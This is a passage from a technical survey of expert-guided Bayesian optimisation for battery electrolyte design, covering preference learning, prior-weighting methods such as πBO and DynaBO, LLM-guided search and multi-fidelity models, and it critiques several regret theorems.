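At 80 per cent accuracy, an answer carries 0.28 bits, a little over a quarter of what a perfect answer would give. This value falls quickly as accuracy drops, and it takes nearly ten answers at 60 per cent to match one at 80. It also falls when the surrogate already predicts the answer with high probability. If the surrogate gives one recipe a 90 per cent chance of being better, an answer from the chemist with 80 per cent accuracy carries only 0.10 bits.

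The majority columns assume independent answers. Even when answers are independent, repeating a question is usually not the best use of the chemist's time. Three independent answers to one question provide 0.59 bits in total, whereas one answer to each of three unrelated questions provides 0.83 bits. Repeating a question makes more sense when a single decision depends on the answer, such as which of two finished candidates goes into production.

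The same person's answers are rarely independent. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it more. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback. This made them much more accurate, but each person's estimates then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people still did. Judging electrolytes is very different from counting asterisks, but repeated estimates from a chemist with years of practice may well show the same pattern.

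Choung and colleagues showed chemists some pairs of molecules twice in two pilot rounds, and individual chemists repeated their earlier choice between 79 and 100 per cent of the time. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of error, a chemist would repeat it only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With the same average error rate, a mix of easy pairs and pure guesses could raise this to at most 80 per cent. As a rule, an expert who agrees with themselves more often than with the test results is repeating some of their mistakes, and asking again won't correct those.

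A second answer from the same expert is more useful if time or new reasoning separates it from the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which averaging two guesses from one person helped more when the second came three weeks later. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes another in which Herzog and Hertwig told participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was closer to the truth. Asking a different chemist is often simpler, provided the two don't share a prejudice. Choung and colleagues found that chemists agreed less with each other (chance-corrected scores of 0.4 and 0.32 in the two rounds) than with their own earlier choices (about 0.6).

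### Learning a ranking from comparisons

Huang and colleagues built a complete method around comparisons. The expert answers all the questions before the first test, and the search then uses what the method has learned from the answers.

The preference network has two identical halves with the same weights. Each half takes one design and produces a score, and a logistic function turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the expert prefers the first design. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network computing the hidden score. The network is Bayesian, so it keeps a distribution over its weights. From a pool of 2,000, the software picks a pair for which plausible settings of the weights give confident but conflicting predictions. After 50 comparisons on three standard datasets, the network predicted 80 to 83 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly, compared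 with 67 to 71 per cent for an older method based on Gaussian processes.

The surrogate shares the preference network's hidden layers. Comparisons don't reveal the objective's scale, so the surrogate has its own output layer, which learns the scale from the tests. The comparisons and the tests start with equal weight in training, but the comparisons' share falls below 8 per cent by the fiftieth test.

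The simulated experts ranked designs by the objective plus a fixed random bias, which Huang and colleagues adjusted to give accuracies from 50 to 90 per cent. Each expert answered 100 comparisons, and the search then ran for 50 tests on four functions with one, two or ten inputs. When experts were at least 60 per cent accurate, the search ended no worse than plain Bayesian optimisation with the same kind of neural surrogate, and the largest gains came early. At 50 per cent accuracy, the search did worse than without an expert.

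Asking the expert for too few comparisons can also harm the search. With only 10, it did worse than plain Bayesian optimisation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In some cases, 50 comparisons did almost as well as 100.

In the user study, eight students with no previous knowledge of the test functions looked at plots of three two-input functions for two minutes. They then answered 25 questions about each function from memory, choosing which of two points had the larger value. Average accuracy was 71.5, 70 and 76.5 per cent for the three functions, and individual results ranged from 52 to 88 per cent. The search that used the students' answers was clearly faster than plain Bayesian optimisation.

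This result is encouraging because the answers contained so little information. A student who is right 70 per cent of the time gives at most 3 bits in 25 answers, enough to narrow the search to an eighth of the space. However, the students had seen the true function, so their errors came from fading memory. A chemist with a wrong theory makes errors of a different kind, and the study can't show how well the method would work with them. Twenty-five questions are also too few to measure a person's accuracy well. Random guessing would equal or beat the lowest score, 13 out of 25, half the time.

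### Choosing the pairs

Labelling random pairs wastes much of an expert's time. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* reports that experts on complex tasks resist the work because there are so many pairs. In its method, the expert first gives promising ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.7 for one input and 0.5 to 0.9 for another, and then labels only pairs drawn from inside that region. For a laser-fusion problem with five inputs, two physicists labelled 100 pairs in about an hour.

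A region that covers half the range of each of five inputs takes up 3 per cent of the space, so a random pair of designs has only about one chance in a thousand of falling entirely inside it. The restriction applies only to the questions, so the search can still test designs elsewhere. But if the physicists choose the wrong region, the labels will rank designs that are all poor and give little information about the rest of the space.

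The evidence on letting software choose the pairs is mixed. Huang and colleagues select the pairs that reveal the most about the expert's ranking, but acknowledge that this ignores the goal of finding the optimum. For example, comparing two bad recipes can reveal a lot about the chemist's views without helping the search. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) tested a rule of this kind in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, and it did worse than random pairs in every test of it. Haltia and colleagues choose pairs by how much the expert's answer should improve the final recommendation, which is closer to what a laboratory wants.

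### The answer screen

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways for people to enter their judgements. They wrote the study in 2022 and published it in 2026. The six interfaces were:

- a slider for rating one item
- a choice between two items
- a separate slider for each of several items
- a strict ranking of several items
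- a ranking that allows ties
- a ranking that allows ties and also shows how far apart the items are

All six interfaces included an "I don't know" option. The analysis covered 360 online participants, 30 for each combination of interface and task. Participants either improved text summaries or adjusted the colours of photographs, while Bayesian optimisation proposed new versions for up to 20 rounds.

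Participants who rated one item at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two. Ranking items took longer per round than choosing between two, but no longer per item. On the text task, participants who had to give a strict ranking answered "I don't know" more often than those who could mark ties, which suggests that some used it to mean "about the same". The optimiser could not use either answer, so Ou and colleagues discarded both.

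Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances when the expert can be asked only a few times, and the choice between two items when speed matters. The evidence for the first recommendation is weaker than they suggest. They report that the ranking with distances led to higher utility than every other interface on both tasks, but on the text task its difference from the other two rankings was not statistically significant. The utility values also come from the participants' own answers, either directly or through the optimiser's model of them, so a clearer interface could raise them without producing better summaries. Participants were about as satisfied with the ranking with distances as with the choice between two items. Both tasks also concerned taste, where the person's judgement is the measurement, so the findings may not apply to a chemist predicting a test result.

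### Wording questions for a language model

Some searches use a language model as the expert, and its answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value elsewhere, changing only the question's wording or format. Predictions improved when the question named the correct family of functions and got worse when it named a wrong one. A warning that many functions could fit the data made the predictions more varied, but an irrelevant warning about food had little effect.

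Asking about all the points in one request, where the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones, produced a more coherent curve than asking about each point separately. But the predictions fitted the given data less well, and the warning had less effect. The language models' final state also depended on the order in which the data arrived, unlike that of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

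These differences also affected optimisation. On Branin, a standard test function, a search that used GPT-4o's separate predictions had lower regret than one that used a Gaussian process. The advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the optimum away from its usual place, which is consistent with the model relying on a familiar shape. Separate questions also worked better than joint ones on this function. In a battery-electrode problem, GPT-5.4 did best with separate questions, and general guidance about the physics improved its results further. Each condition had only ten runs, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

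Anyone who uses a language model as the expert should settle the wording of the questions before the search starts, keep a record of it, and ask about each design in a separate request. A hint about the shape of the objective is also expert advice and can be wrong.

### When to ask

Asking the expert everything before the first test is easy to organise, but the expert then cannot respond to the results. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticises ColaBO for this, because it takes the expert's preference only once, at the start. Asking at every round lets the expert respond, but the search has to wait for each answer. The wait hardly matters when a cell takes a week to test, but a robotic laboratory that runs through the night would stand idle until the chemist came in.

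Kristiadi and colleagues let the expert answer at any time. One process runs the search, while another shows the expert pairs of designs that the search has already tested and updates a Bradley–Terry model with each answer. The search uses whatever version of that model is available. It draws one plausible objective $\hat f$ from the surrogate and one plausible preference function $\hat r$ from the expert model, and tests the design with the highest value of

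$$\hat f(x) + \gamma\,\hat r(x)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the search trusts the expert.

In the simulations, three answers arrived with a fixed probability at each step. With a Gaussian process surrogate, a probability of 10 per cent, or fewer than 100 answers per run on average, was enough to improve the search significantly on all four test functions. With a neural network surrogate, the answers made the search worse in some cases. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to keeping $\gamma$ at 1 throughout, and suggest lowering it as test results accumulate.

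The simulated expert was unrealistically good, because it always preferred the design closer to the true optimum. Test results don't show that distance, so its answers added information even about designs that had already been tested. A chemist who only judges which of two tested cells lasts longer would be repeating the results. In another experiment, the simulated expert preferred designs far from the optimum, and the search moved toward them. A laboratory wants this if the chemist is adding a constraint, such as avoiding a toxic solvent, but not if the chemist is mistaken.

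The software can also choose when to consult the expert. At each step, the method of Haltia and colleagues estimates how much a test or an expert comparison would improve the final recommendation, divides each estimate by the amount of budget the action would use, and takes the action with the higher ratio. In a simulation with six inputs, where a test used five times as much of the budget as a comparison, comparisons made up 95 per cent of the first quarter of the budget and 4 per cent of the last. Their share of the first quarter fell to 31 per cent when the comparison noise was as large as the spread of the objective. The method requested no comparisons when each one used twice as much of the budget as a test.

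In a battery laboratory, testing a cell costs thousands of times as much as asking the chemist a question, so the number of questions is limited by the chemist's patience. A few questions each week while the cells are cycling would suit both the chemist and the search, as long as the laboratory records the answers before the results come in.

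## Steering the search by the expert's belief and letting it fade

Suppose we have turned the chemist's answers into a belief about the optimum, $\pi(x)$, which is high for recipes that could be the best and low elsewhere. The search can use this belief to choose its tests, but if the belief is wrong, the laboratory will spend weeks testing poor recipes. One way to limit this waste is to let the belief guide the early tests, when the surrogate has little data, and to reduce its influence as results come in.

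Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, multiply the acquisition function $\alpha_t$ by the belief raised to a shrinking power:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \alpha_t(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/t}$$

Here $t$ is the round and $\beta$ sets the strength of the belief (it is unrelated to the multiplier in the upper confidence bound). As $t$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the weight approaches 1 for every recipe, so the belief gradually stops influencing the search. The method also draws its starting designs from the belief. In code, it changes one line of the usual loop.

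### The cost of a wrong belief

Suppose the chemist rates a poor region ten times more likely than the right one to contain the best recipe. The table shows how many times higher the right region's acquisition value must be before the search tests it.

| Round | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,154 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.07 |

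In the first round, the search follows the chemist almost regardless of what the surrogate predicts. Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the number of rounds, so a laboratory with 30 tests would use 3. If the laboratory copied the value of 10 from their 100-round experiments, the wrong region would still have a more than twofold advantage at the last test.

In the example from the start of this report, design A had an expected improvement of 0.40 and design B had 0.76, so plain Bayesian optimisation would test B. If the chemist thinks A is ten times as likely as B to be the best and nothing else changes, a search with $\beta = 3$ ranks A above B through round 10, and raising $\beta$ to 10 extends this through round 35.

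In a real search, the acquisition values do change, which can correct the search before the belief fades. Expected improvement falls steeply in a region that has produced poor results. If two recipes are equally uncertain, one predicted to fall three standard deviations below the best result has about a thousandth of the expected improvement of one predicted to match it. The upper confidence bound varies much less, and adding a constant to the objective changes the ratios between its values. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore subtract the best result so far from all the results before they apply the belief to the bound.

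A tenfold difference in belief between recipes is mild when there are five ingredients. The neural-network experiments used beliefs built from normal distributions centred on a default setting, with a standard deviation of a quarter of each input's range. For any one input, the belief at the edge of the range is only 7.4 times lower than at the centre, but for five independent inputs, the belief in a corner recipe is about 22,000 times lower than in the central one. With $\beta = 3$, the corner still needs an acquisition value 20 times higher than the centre's at round 10, and 2.7 times higher at round 30, to be chosen over it.

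The belief must also never be exactly zero for any recipe, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero and the search would never test that recipe. To prevent this, Hvarfner and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to the belief everywhere. This preserves the long-run guarantee but helps little in a short search. If the belief peaks at 1 and $\beta = 3$, a recipe at this floor needs an acquisition value about 4,000 times as high to be chosen over one at the peak in round 10, and 16 times as high in round 30.

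The main robustness test of πBO used a standard two-input function and two simulated tuning problems with six and eight inputs. Strong beliefs had a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the range and were centred very close to the optimum. Weak beliefs had a standard deviation of 10 per cent and were less well centred. Wrong beliefs were as narrow as the strong ones but were centred on the worst point. The baseline was a search that tried the belief's peak at the start and then ignored the belief. With strong and weak beliefs, πBO's simple regret was up to ten times lower than the baseline's. With wrong beliefs, πBO caught up to about the same regret as the baseline, but it had 100 rounds to do so. A larger $\beta$ improved results with good beliefs but slowed recovery from bad ones.

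The most striking result was in training an image classifier, where πBO did better after four tests than plain Bayesian optimisation did after 50. The belief was centred on published settings that the original developers had already tuned, so the result shows how much excellent advice can help.

### Learning the belief from comparisons

πBO needs the chemist to supply the whole belief as a function. CoExBO, the method of Adachi and colleagues, builds it from comparisons instead. The chemist starts by comparing random pairs of recipes. A Gaussian process learns $g(x,x')$, the degree to which the chemist prefers $x$ to $x'$, and the belief in a recipe is its average over all possible rivals:

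$$\hat\pi(x) = \int g(x,x')\,dx'$$

If the inputs are scaled so that the whole space has volume 1, a recipe scores about 0.9 when the chemist would prefer it to nine out of ten random recipes.

In each round, the software uses the surrogate and the current belief to propose two recipes. To help the chemist choose, it shows Shapley values, which divide each recipe's predicted value, uncertainty and acquisition score among the ingredients according to how much each contributed. The chemist picks one recipe, the laboratory tests it, and the software adds the choice to its record of comparisons. The software then estimates how likely it is that the chemist picked the better recipe.

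These explanations may help a chemist notice a mistake, but they may also make the answers less independent, because a chemist who has seen the surrogate's prediction can simply agree with it.

To combine the belief with the surrogate, CoExBO rescales the belief into a second estimate of the objective and averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. The weight on the chemist's estimate works out as

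$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma t^2 + v/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the surrogate's variance at the recipe, $v$ is the variance of the rescaled belief, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of fading. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the weight cannot exceed 0.99 at round 1, 0.5 at round 10 or 0.1 at round 30.

The term $v$ improves on πBO by accounting for how much the chemist has answered and how consistently. If the answers are few or inconsistent, $v$ is large and the belief has little influence from the start. πBO would give a belief based on five answers the same influence as one based on 500 if the two functions were the same. However, $v$ doesn't measure bias. A chemist with a fixed prejudice answers consistently, so $v$ is small and only the fading reduces the prejudice's influence on the search.

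Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with human experts on lithium-ion battery design and report a significant speed-up over eight common methods. This speed-up is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much came from the learned belief, the explanations or the expert's choice in every round.

### Adding beliefs during the search

A chemist who has seen ten results may have a better idea than the one they started with. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, extend πBO to beliefs that arrive while the search is running. Their method, DynaBO, multiplies the acquisition function by a sum of beliefs:

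$$\alpha_t(x)\sum_{m} \pi_m(x)^{\beta/(t - t_m)}$$

Here $t_m$ is the round in which the expert gave belief $m$, so each belief fades according to its own age.

The authors chose a sum because a product would penalise any recipe that scored poorly under even one belief. With a sum, a recipe can score well overall if it scores well under any one belief. In their tests, the sum did much better than the product when the beliefs were helpful, and there was no difference when they were deceptive.

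The sum can also weaken later beliefs. If every belief has a maximum of 1, as the convergence theorem assumes, an old belief that has faded adds about 1 to every recipe's weight. A new belief adds between 0 and 1, so it can at most double one recipe's weight relative to another's. On its own, the same belief could change that ratio by a factor of billions. This limits both the harm from a bad second opinion and the benefit from a good one. The limit doesn't apply to beliefs expressed as probability densities, since a narrow density can rise far above 1.

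DynaBO also tests each belief before using it. The software draws 500 designs from the belief and 500 from a normal distribution around the best design so far, with the same spread. For an objective to be maximised, it gives each design the optimistic score $\mu(x) + \kappa\sigma(x)$, and it accepts the belief if

$$\text{average score under the belief} - \text{average score around the best design} \ge \tau$$

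In the main experiments $\tau$ was −0.15, so the believed region could look slightly worse and still pass. That value suited the error rates in those experiments, but because $\tau$ is in the units of the objective, a laboratory that measures cell life in hundreds of cycles would have to choose its own.

Fehring and colleagues simulated the experts in these experiments. They first ran long searches on each problem and grouped the designs they found into clusters. "Expert" beliefs pointed to the best design in a cluster that was better than the current best design, and "advanced" beliefs to a random design in such a cluster. "Local" beliefs pointed to a good cluster near the current best, and "deceptive" beliefs to the worst design in one of the five worst clusters. The table gives the mean regret on four neural-network tuning problems, with 30 runs of each.

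| Kind of belief | All beliefs accepted | With the rejection test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Advanced | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Local | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Deceptive | 0.103 | 0.077 |

The test reduced the regret from deceptive beliefs by a quarter. It appeared to increase regret with expert and advanced beliefs, but the standard errors are about 0.002 to 0.003, so that increase could be due to chance.

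The test also made strong beliefs safer. With the test in place, raising $\beta$ from a fiftieth of the budget to two fifths reduced regret with expert beliefs from 0.033 to 0.021. Regret with deceptive beliefs rose only from 0.075 to 0.077, compared with a rise from 0.096 to 0.107 without the test.

Changing how fast the beliefs faded involved a harder trade-off. When they faded with the fifth power of their age instead of the age itself, regret fell from 0.102 to 0.084 with deceptive beliefs but rose from 0.025 to 0.033 with expert beliefs. Whoever sets the schedule therefore has to guess how good the expert is. Methods that use evidence to set the level of trust are meant to avoid this guess.

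DynaBO generally did better than πBO, but it received several beliefs during each run while πBO received only the first, which gave DynaBO an advantage when beliefs were helpful. On two of the four problems, πBO was ahead until the second belief arrived, because DynaBO had been too quick to reject good beliefs. On a language-model training problem, DynaBO's test often failed to recognise deceptive beliefs. The authors suspect this was because the good and bad regions were closer together than in the other problems.

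### When the test rejects good advice

The rejection test checks the chemist against the surrogate's predictions, but we ask the chemist because the surrogate may be wrong. We can see when this causes trouble using the surrogate from the earlier electrolyte example, with a prior mean of 3, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. We set $\kappa = 2$ and $\tau = -1$, and represent each region by a single recipe.

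The best cell so far scored 6. A similar recipe has a covariance of 3.6 with that cell, a mean of 5.16 and a standard deviation of 1.19, so its optimistic score is 7.5. The chemist now recommends a new region.

- If the region resembles nothing the laboratory has tested, its optimistic score is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7.0. The difference is −0.5, and the software accepts the belief.
- If the surrogate treats the region as similar to a cell that scored 1, again with a covariance of 3.6, the mean is 1.56 and the optimistic score is 3.9. The difference is −3.6, and the software rejects the belief.

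The surrogate's length-scale determines which case applies. If the length-scale is too long, one failed cell counts against recipes that have little in common with its own. This mistake is most likely at the start of the search, when the length-scale is still uncertain and a good belief would be most useful.

The same thing can happen when performance changes abruptly. Suppose every cell with less than a certain amount of an additive has failed, and the chemist knows that the additive starts to work just above that amount. A smooth surrogate will predict more failures there, so the test will reject the advice. The test also averages over the whole believed region, so a narrow peak surrounded by poor recipes may not raise the average enough for the advice to pass.

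The test can just as easily accept bad advice about untested regions, because a very uncertain surrogate gives those regions high optimistic scores. It can only detect advice that conflicts with existing results.

Fehring and colleagues suggest showing users the rejection as a warning they can overrule. This makes sense for a battery laboratory, where the chemist may be able to explain why the new region differs from the cell that failed. The laboratory can also retest a rejected belief a few weeks later, when the surrogate has more data.

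### The long run and the first 30 tests

All three methods come with a no-harm guarantee, but each is a statement about the limit of a very long search. For πBO with expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound on the loss after $n$ tests is at most $C_n$ times the bound for plain expected improvement, where

$$C_n = \left(\frac{\max_x \pi(x)}{\min_x \pi(x)}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

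If $\beta$ stays fixed, $C_n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however wrong the belief is. Adachi and colleagues likewise guarantee that CoExBO approaches plain Bayesian optimisation in the limit, even with an adversarial expert. Under the DynaBO theorem, simple regret with the upper confidence bound goes to zero with probability one. The theorem assumes a finite number of beliefs, so it doesn't cover an expert who supplies new ones indefinitely.

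When $\beta$ is set to a tenth of the budget, it grows with the budget, so the exponent in the last round is 0.1 whether the budget is 30 tests or 3,000. The final value of $C_n$ is then 1.26 for a belief with a tenfold range, 2.7 for the five-ingredient belief described above, and 16 for a belief that runs from 1 down to the floor of $10^{-12}$.

If the laboratory kept $\beta$ at 3 and continued testing, $C_n$ would fall below 1.1 at test 73 for the tenfold belief and at test 870 for the belief that reaches the floor. At one test a week, 870 tests would take almost 17 years. $C_n$ multiplies an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

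A laboratory with 30 tests can't use these theorems to work out how many tests a bad belief would waste, but it can estimate the number by simulation. It can take an artificial objective with a similar number of inputs, place a belief on the objective's worst region, and run the search many times with the planned $\beta$. If the search usually needs 25 of its 30 tests to catch up with plain Bayesian optimisation, the belief is too strong.

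### A speed-up theorem that fails for the wrong region

Fehring and colleagues also offer a theorem about finite searches. Suppose the belief is strong enough that each of the first $T$ tests falls in a region $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem then bounds the expected cumulative regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le C\sqrt{T\,\beta_T^{\mathrm{UCB}}\,\gamma_T(U)} + \delta T B$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ is the largest possible shortfall, and the other terms are those of the standard regret bound, except that $\gamma_T$ is now limited to what tests can reveal inside $U$. There is less to learn about a small region than about the whole space, so $\gamma_T(U)$ is smaller and the bound is lower. According to the paper, this holds whether or not $U$ contains the optimum.

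This can't be right. Suppose the best recipe lies outside $U$ and every recipe inside falls short of it by at least $\Delta$. Each test in $U$ then adds at least $\Delta$ to the regret, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge (1-\delta)\,T\Delta$$

This grows in proportion to $T$. For common kernels, the square-root term in the theorem grows more slowly than $T$, and a strong enough belief makes $\delta$ as small as we like. In a long enough search, the theorem's upper bound would therefore be lower than the actual regret. In the electrolyte search, if the gap is 100 cycles ($\Delta = 1$) and all 30 tests fall in $U$, cumulative regret is at least 30 and simple regret never drops below 1. More tests in $U$ teach the laboratory more about $U$ but don't reduce the gap.

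The error in the proof is its use of the standard upper confidence bound argument. That argument assumes the search always tests the design with the highest bound in the whole space. The tested design's bound is then at least as high as the optimum's, which limits the shortfall to a multiple of the uncertainty at the tested design. The argument no longer applies when a belief keeps the search inside $U$, because the search then skips designs outside $U$ that have higher bounds.

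If the region $U$ misses the optimum, the bound needs an extra term proportional to $T\Delta$. Even if $U$ contains the optimum, the belief must be nearly flat within $U$, because otherwise it can draw the search to the wrong part. The long-run convergence theorem doesn't depend on this step. In that theorem, the belief eventually fades enough for the search to leave $U$.

### Raising the surrogate's mean instead

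πBO and DynaBO change which design the laboratory tests next, but the surrogate's predictions still depend only on the test results. LGBO, the method in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization*, changes the predictions themselves, and its expert is a language model. In each round, the language model receives background on the problem, the results so far and its own earlier reasoning. It replies with either a region or a single recipe, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The software then raises the surrogate's mean:

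$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \lambda\sum_g a_g\,k(x, x_g)$$

The points $x_g$ cover the recommended region, the weights $a_g$ average over them, and $k$ is the surrogate's current covariance. Predicted values also rise for recipes similar to those in the region, while the uncertainty stays the same everywhere. The software chooses $\lambda$ so that the region's average predicted value rises by $c$ times that average's standard deviation.

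For a single recommended recipe with a standard deviation of 2, advice with a confidence of 0.8 raises the predicted value by 1.6. If the laboratory tests a similar recipe and the standard deviation drops to 1.19, the same advice raises it by only 0.95. A search that uses the upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 2 would score the recommended recipe as if the multiplier were 2.8.

The advice therefore fades only where the laboratory has collected data, regardless of the number of rounds. In an untested region it keeps its full effect, even at round 30. This helps if the language model produces a useful suggestion late in the search, but repeated bad advice about untested regions never weakens. The lift can also distort the final choice. A laboratory that picks the recipe with the highest predicted value should remove the lift first, or the language model's advice will count as if it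 were a test result.

In a laboratory test on electrolytes for iron–chromium flow batteries, LGBO reached 90 per cent of the best observed value within six rounds. Plain Bayesian optimisation and LLAMBO, an earlier method that uses a language model to suggest candidates, both needed more than ten. LGBO started from recipes that the language model had proposed, which may explain part of its lead over plain Bayesian optimisation, but not its lead over LLAMBO, which had the same starting recipes. On a chromatography problem, when random regions replaced the language model's, the search made slower early progress and spent more rounds exploring.

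The paper also gives a regret bound for bad advice, in a simplified case where one lift $\tau(x) = \lambda g(x)$ stays fixed for the whole search:

$$R_T \le 2\sqrt{2\,\gamma_T\,T\;\beta_T\!\left(B_0 + \lambda\lVert g\rVert\right)}$$

$B_0$ limits the norm of the objective, a measure of how large and irregular the function is, and $\lambda\lVert g\rVert$ is the norm of the lift. If $B_0$ is 5 and the lift has a norm of 1, the bound rises by at most 20 per cent. Regret still grows more slowly than $T$ for common kernels, so wrong advice would slow the search but not trap it.

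The proof contains a mistake, but this part can be repaired. It subtracts the lift from the objective to get $f' = f - \tau$, then treats a shortfall in $f'$ as an equal shortfall in $f$. The two differ whenever the lift at the tested recipe differs from the lift at the optimum. The selection rule in the theorem also maximises $f'$, which would steer the search away from the region the language model recommended. Adding the lift back before choosing the next test fixes both problems and matches how the mean shift works in the method. The bound for bad advice then holds.

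The tighter bound for good advice is less useful because it requires $\lambda$ to have exactly the right value, which depends on the unknown objective. With that value, the bound replaces $B_0$ with $B_0\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the alignment between the lift and the objective, so an alignment of 0.6 would reduce the norm by 20 per cent. LGBO instead sets $\lambda$ from the language model's stated confidence, and a lift that is too strong can loosen the bound even when it points to the right region. Neither bound covers the battery experiment, in which the language model could change its recommendation every round and the software used a form of expected improvement.

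## Treating the expert as a cheap and doubtful measurement

Someone who uses πBO or DynaBO has to decide how strongly to believe the chemist before seeing much evidence. Multi-fidelity optimisation relies more on the data. It treats the chemist as an auxiliary source, a cheap and imperfect instrument that measures something related to cell life, and estimates the strength of that relationship from the test results. Engineers use the same approach to combine a detailed simulation with a rough one.

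### One model for the tests and the chemist

Let $s(x)$ be the lifetime the chemist would predict for recipe $x$, leaving out random variation between answers. The usual model, which Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2000, links it to the objective like this:

$$f(x) = \rho\,s(x) + \delta(x)$$

The number $\rho$ sets how much the objective changes when the chemist's prediction changes by one unit, and $\delta$ is the remaining difference. Both $s$ and $\delta$ are Gaussian processes, independent of each other, which gives these covariances:

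$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), s(x')) = \rho\,k_s(x,x'), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(f(x), f(x')) = \rho^2 k_s(x,x') + k_\delta(x,x')$$

The software can then put test results and the chemist's answers into one list and apply the same formulas as for an ordinary surrogate.

If $\rho$ is 1 and $\delta$ is small, an answer from the chemist is nearly as good as a test. A negative $\rho$ means the chemist tends to rank recipes the wrong way round, and the model corrects for it. If $\rho$ is near 0, the objective is almost entirely $\delta$. The chemist's answers then contain almost no information about cell life, and the model's predictions are close to those of plain Bayesian optimisation.

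Unlike a model with only a noise term, this one can represent bias. Suppose a recipe's lifetime has a prior mean of 3 and a prior variance of 4, with $\rho = 1$, and 3 of that variance comes from $s$ and 1 from $\delta$. The chemist's answers have a noise variance of 1. One answer of 6 moves the mean to 5.25 and reduces the variance to 1.75. A hundred independent answers that average 6 move the mean to 5.99, but the variance is still 1.01 because only tests can reduce the part that comes from $\delta$.

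The scale factor $\rho$ is hard to learn from a few tests. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, point out that so few results can't separate it from the difference. Suppose the chemist predicts 4 and 6 for two recipes and the tests return 5 and 6. A $\rho$ of 0.5 with a constant difference of 3 fits both results exactly, and so does a $\rho$ of 1 with differences of 1 and 0. For a recipe that the chemist scores at 10, the first fit predicts 8 and the second predicts between 10 and 11.

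A laboratory also can't replace all its tests with questions to the expert. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the objective into a part that the cheap sources reflect and a part that they don't. If the search queries only the cheap sources, its prediction converges to the part they reflect. Whenever the missing part moves the optimum, regret approaches a positive number instead of zero, even if the search knows the exact correlations between the sources. In the electrolyte model, the missing part is $\delta$, so with no tests and a positive $\rho$, the software would recommend the chemist's favourite recipe.

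### Paying for information

In each round, a multi-fidelity search chooses both a recipe and whether to test it or ask about it. Like the method of Haltia and colleagues, it usually weighs the expected benefit of each query against its cost. A common measure of benefit is information about the objective's best value, $f^*$, which gives each query this score:

$$\frac{I(\text{answer};\, f^*)}{\lambda}$$

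Here $I$ is the expected information from the answer about $f^*$, and $\lambda$ measures the resources the query uses. If a question uses a fifth of the resources of a test, the search asks it whenever the answer is expected to be worth more than a fifth of a test.

Mikkola and colleagues showed that an irrelevant auxiliary source can make the standard method, max-value entropy search, perform worse than it would without the source. Their objective was the Hartmann function, a six-input test function, and each query to the source counted as 0.2 of a test of the objective. When the source was a slightly altered copy of the objective, the search converged faster with it than without it. When the source was the Rosenbrock function, which is unrelated to the objective, the method still sent 58 per cent of its queries there, compared with 62 per cent for the near-copy. Over 100 repetitions, it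 never reached the low regret of the search that ignored the source.

Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the method used too many rounds to learn that the two functions were unrelated. This is probably not the whole explanation, because each query in those rounds counted as a fifth of a full evaluation, and together they used only about 22 per cent of the budget.

The joint model may be part of the cause. It treats the source as the objective plus an independent error, so it can represent an irrelevant source only if the source varies far more than the objective. Suppose two unrelated functions both have variance $v$ and the model is fitted to their values at the same designs. Their difference has variance $2v$, so the best-fitting model gives the objective a variance of $v$ and the error a variance of $2v$. The implied correlation is $\sqrt{v/3v} = 0.58$, although the true correlation is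 zero. Mikkola and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other joint models, but both have the same form. A model with a free $\rho$ might have detected the irrelevant source sooner.

Making each query to the source use more of the budget didn't help either. When a query to the Rosenbrock function used 0.8 times as much of the budget as a test, the standard method spent 82 per cent of its budget on those queries.

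### Two searches side by side

Mikkola and colleagues' remedy, rMFBO, runs the joint search alongside a cautious search that uses only the objective. Each round goes as follows.

1. The cautious search, which has its own surrogate, picks the recipe it would test next.
2. The joint search picks the query it prefers, which may be a test or a question to the chemist.
3. The software checks the variance condition: the joint model's standard deviation for the objective, at the cautious search's recipe, must be at most $c_1$.
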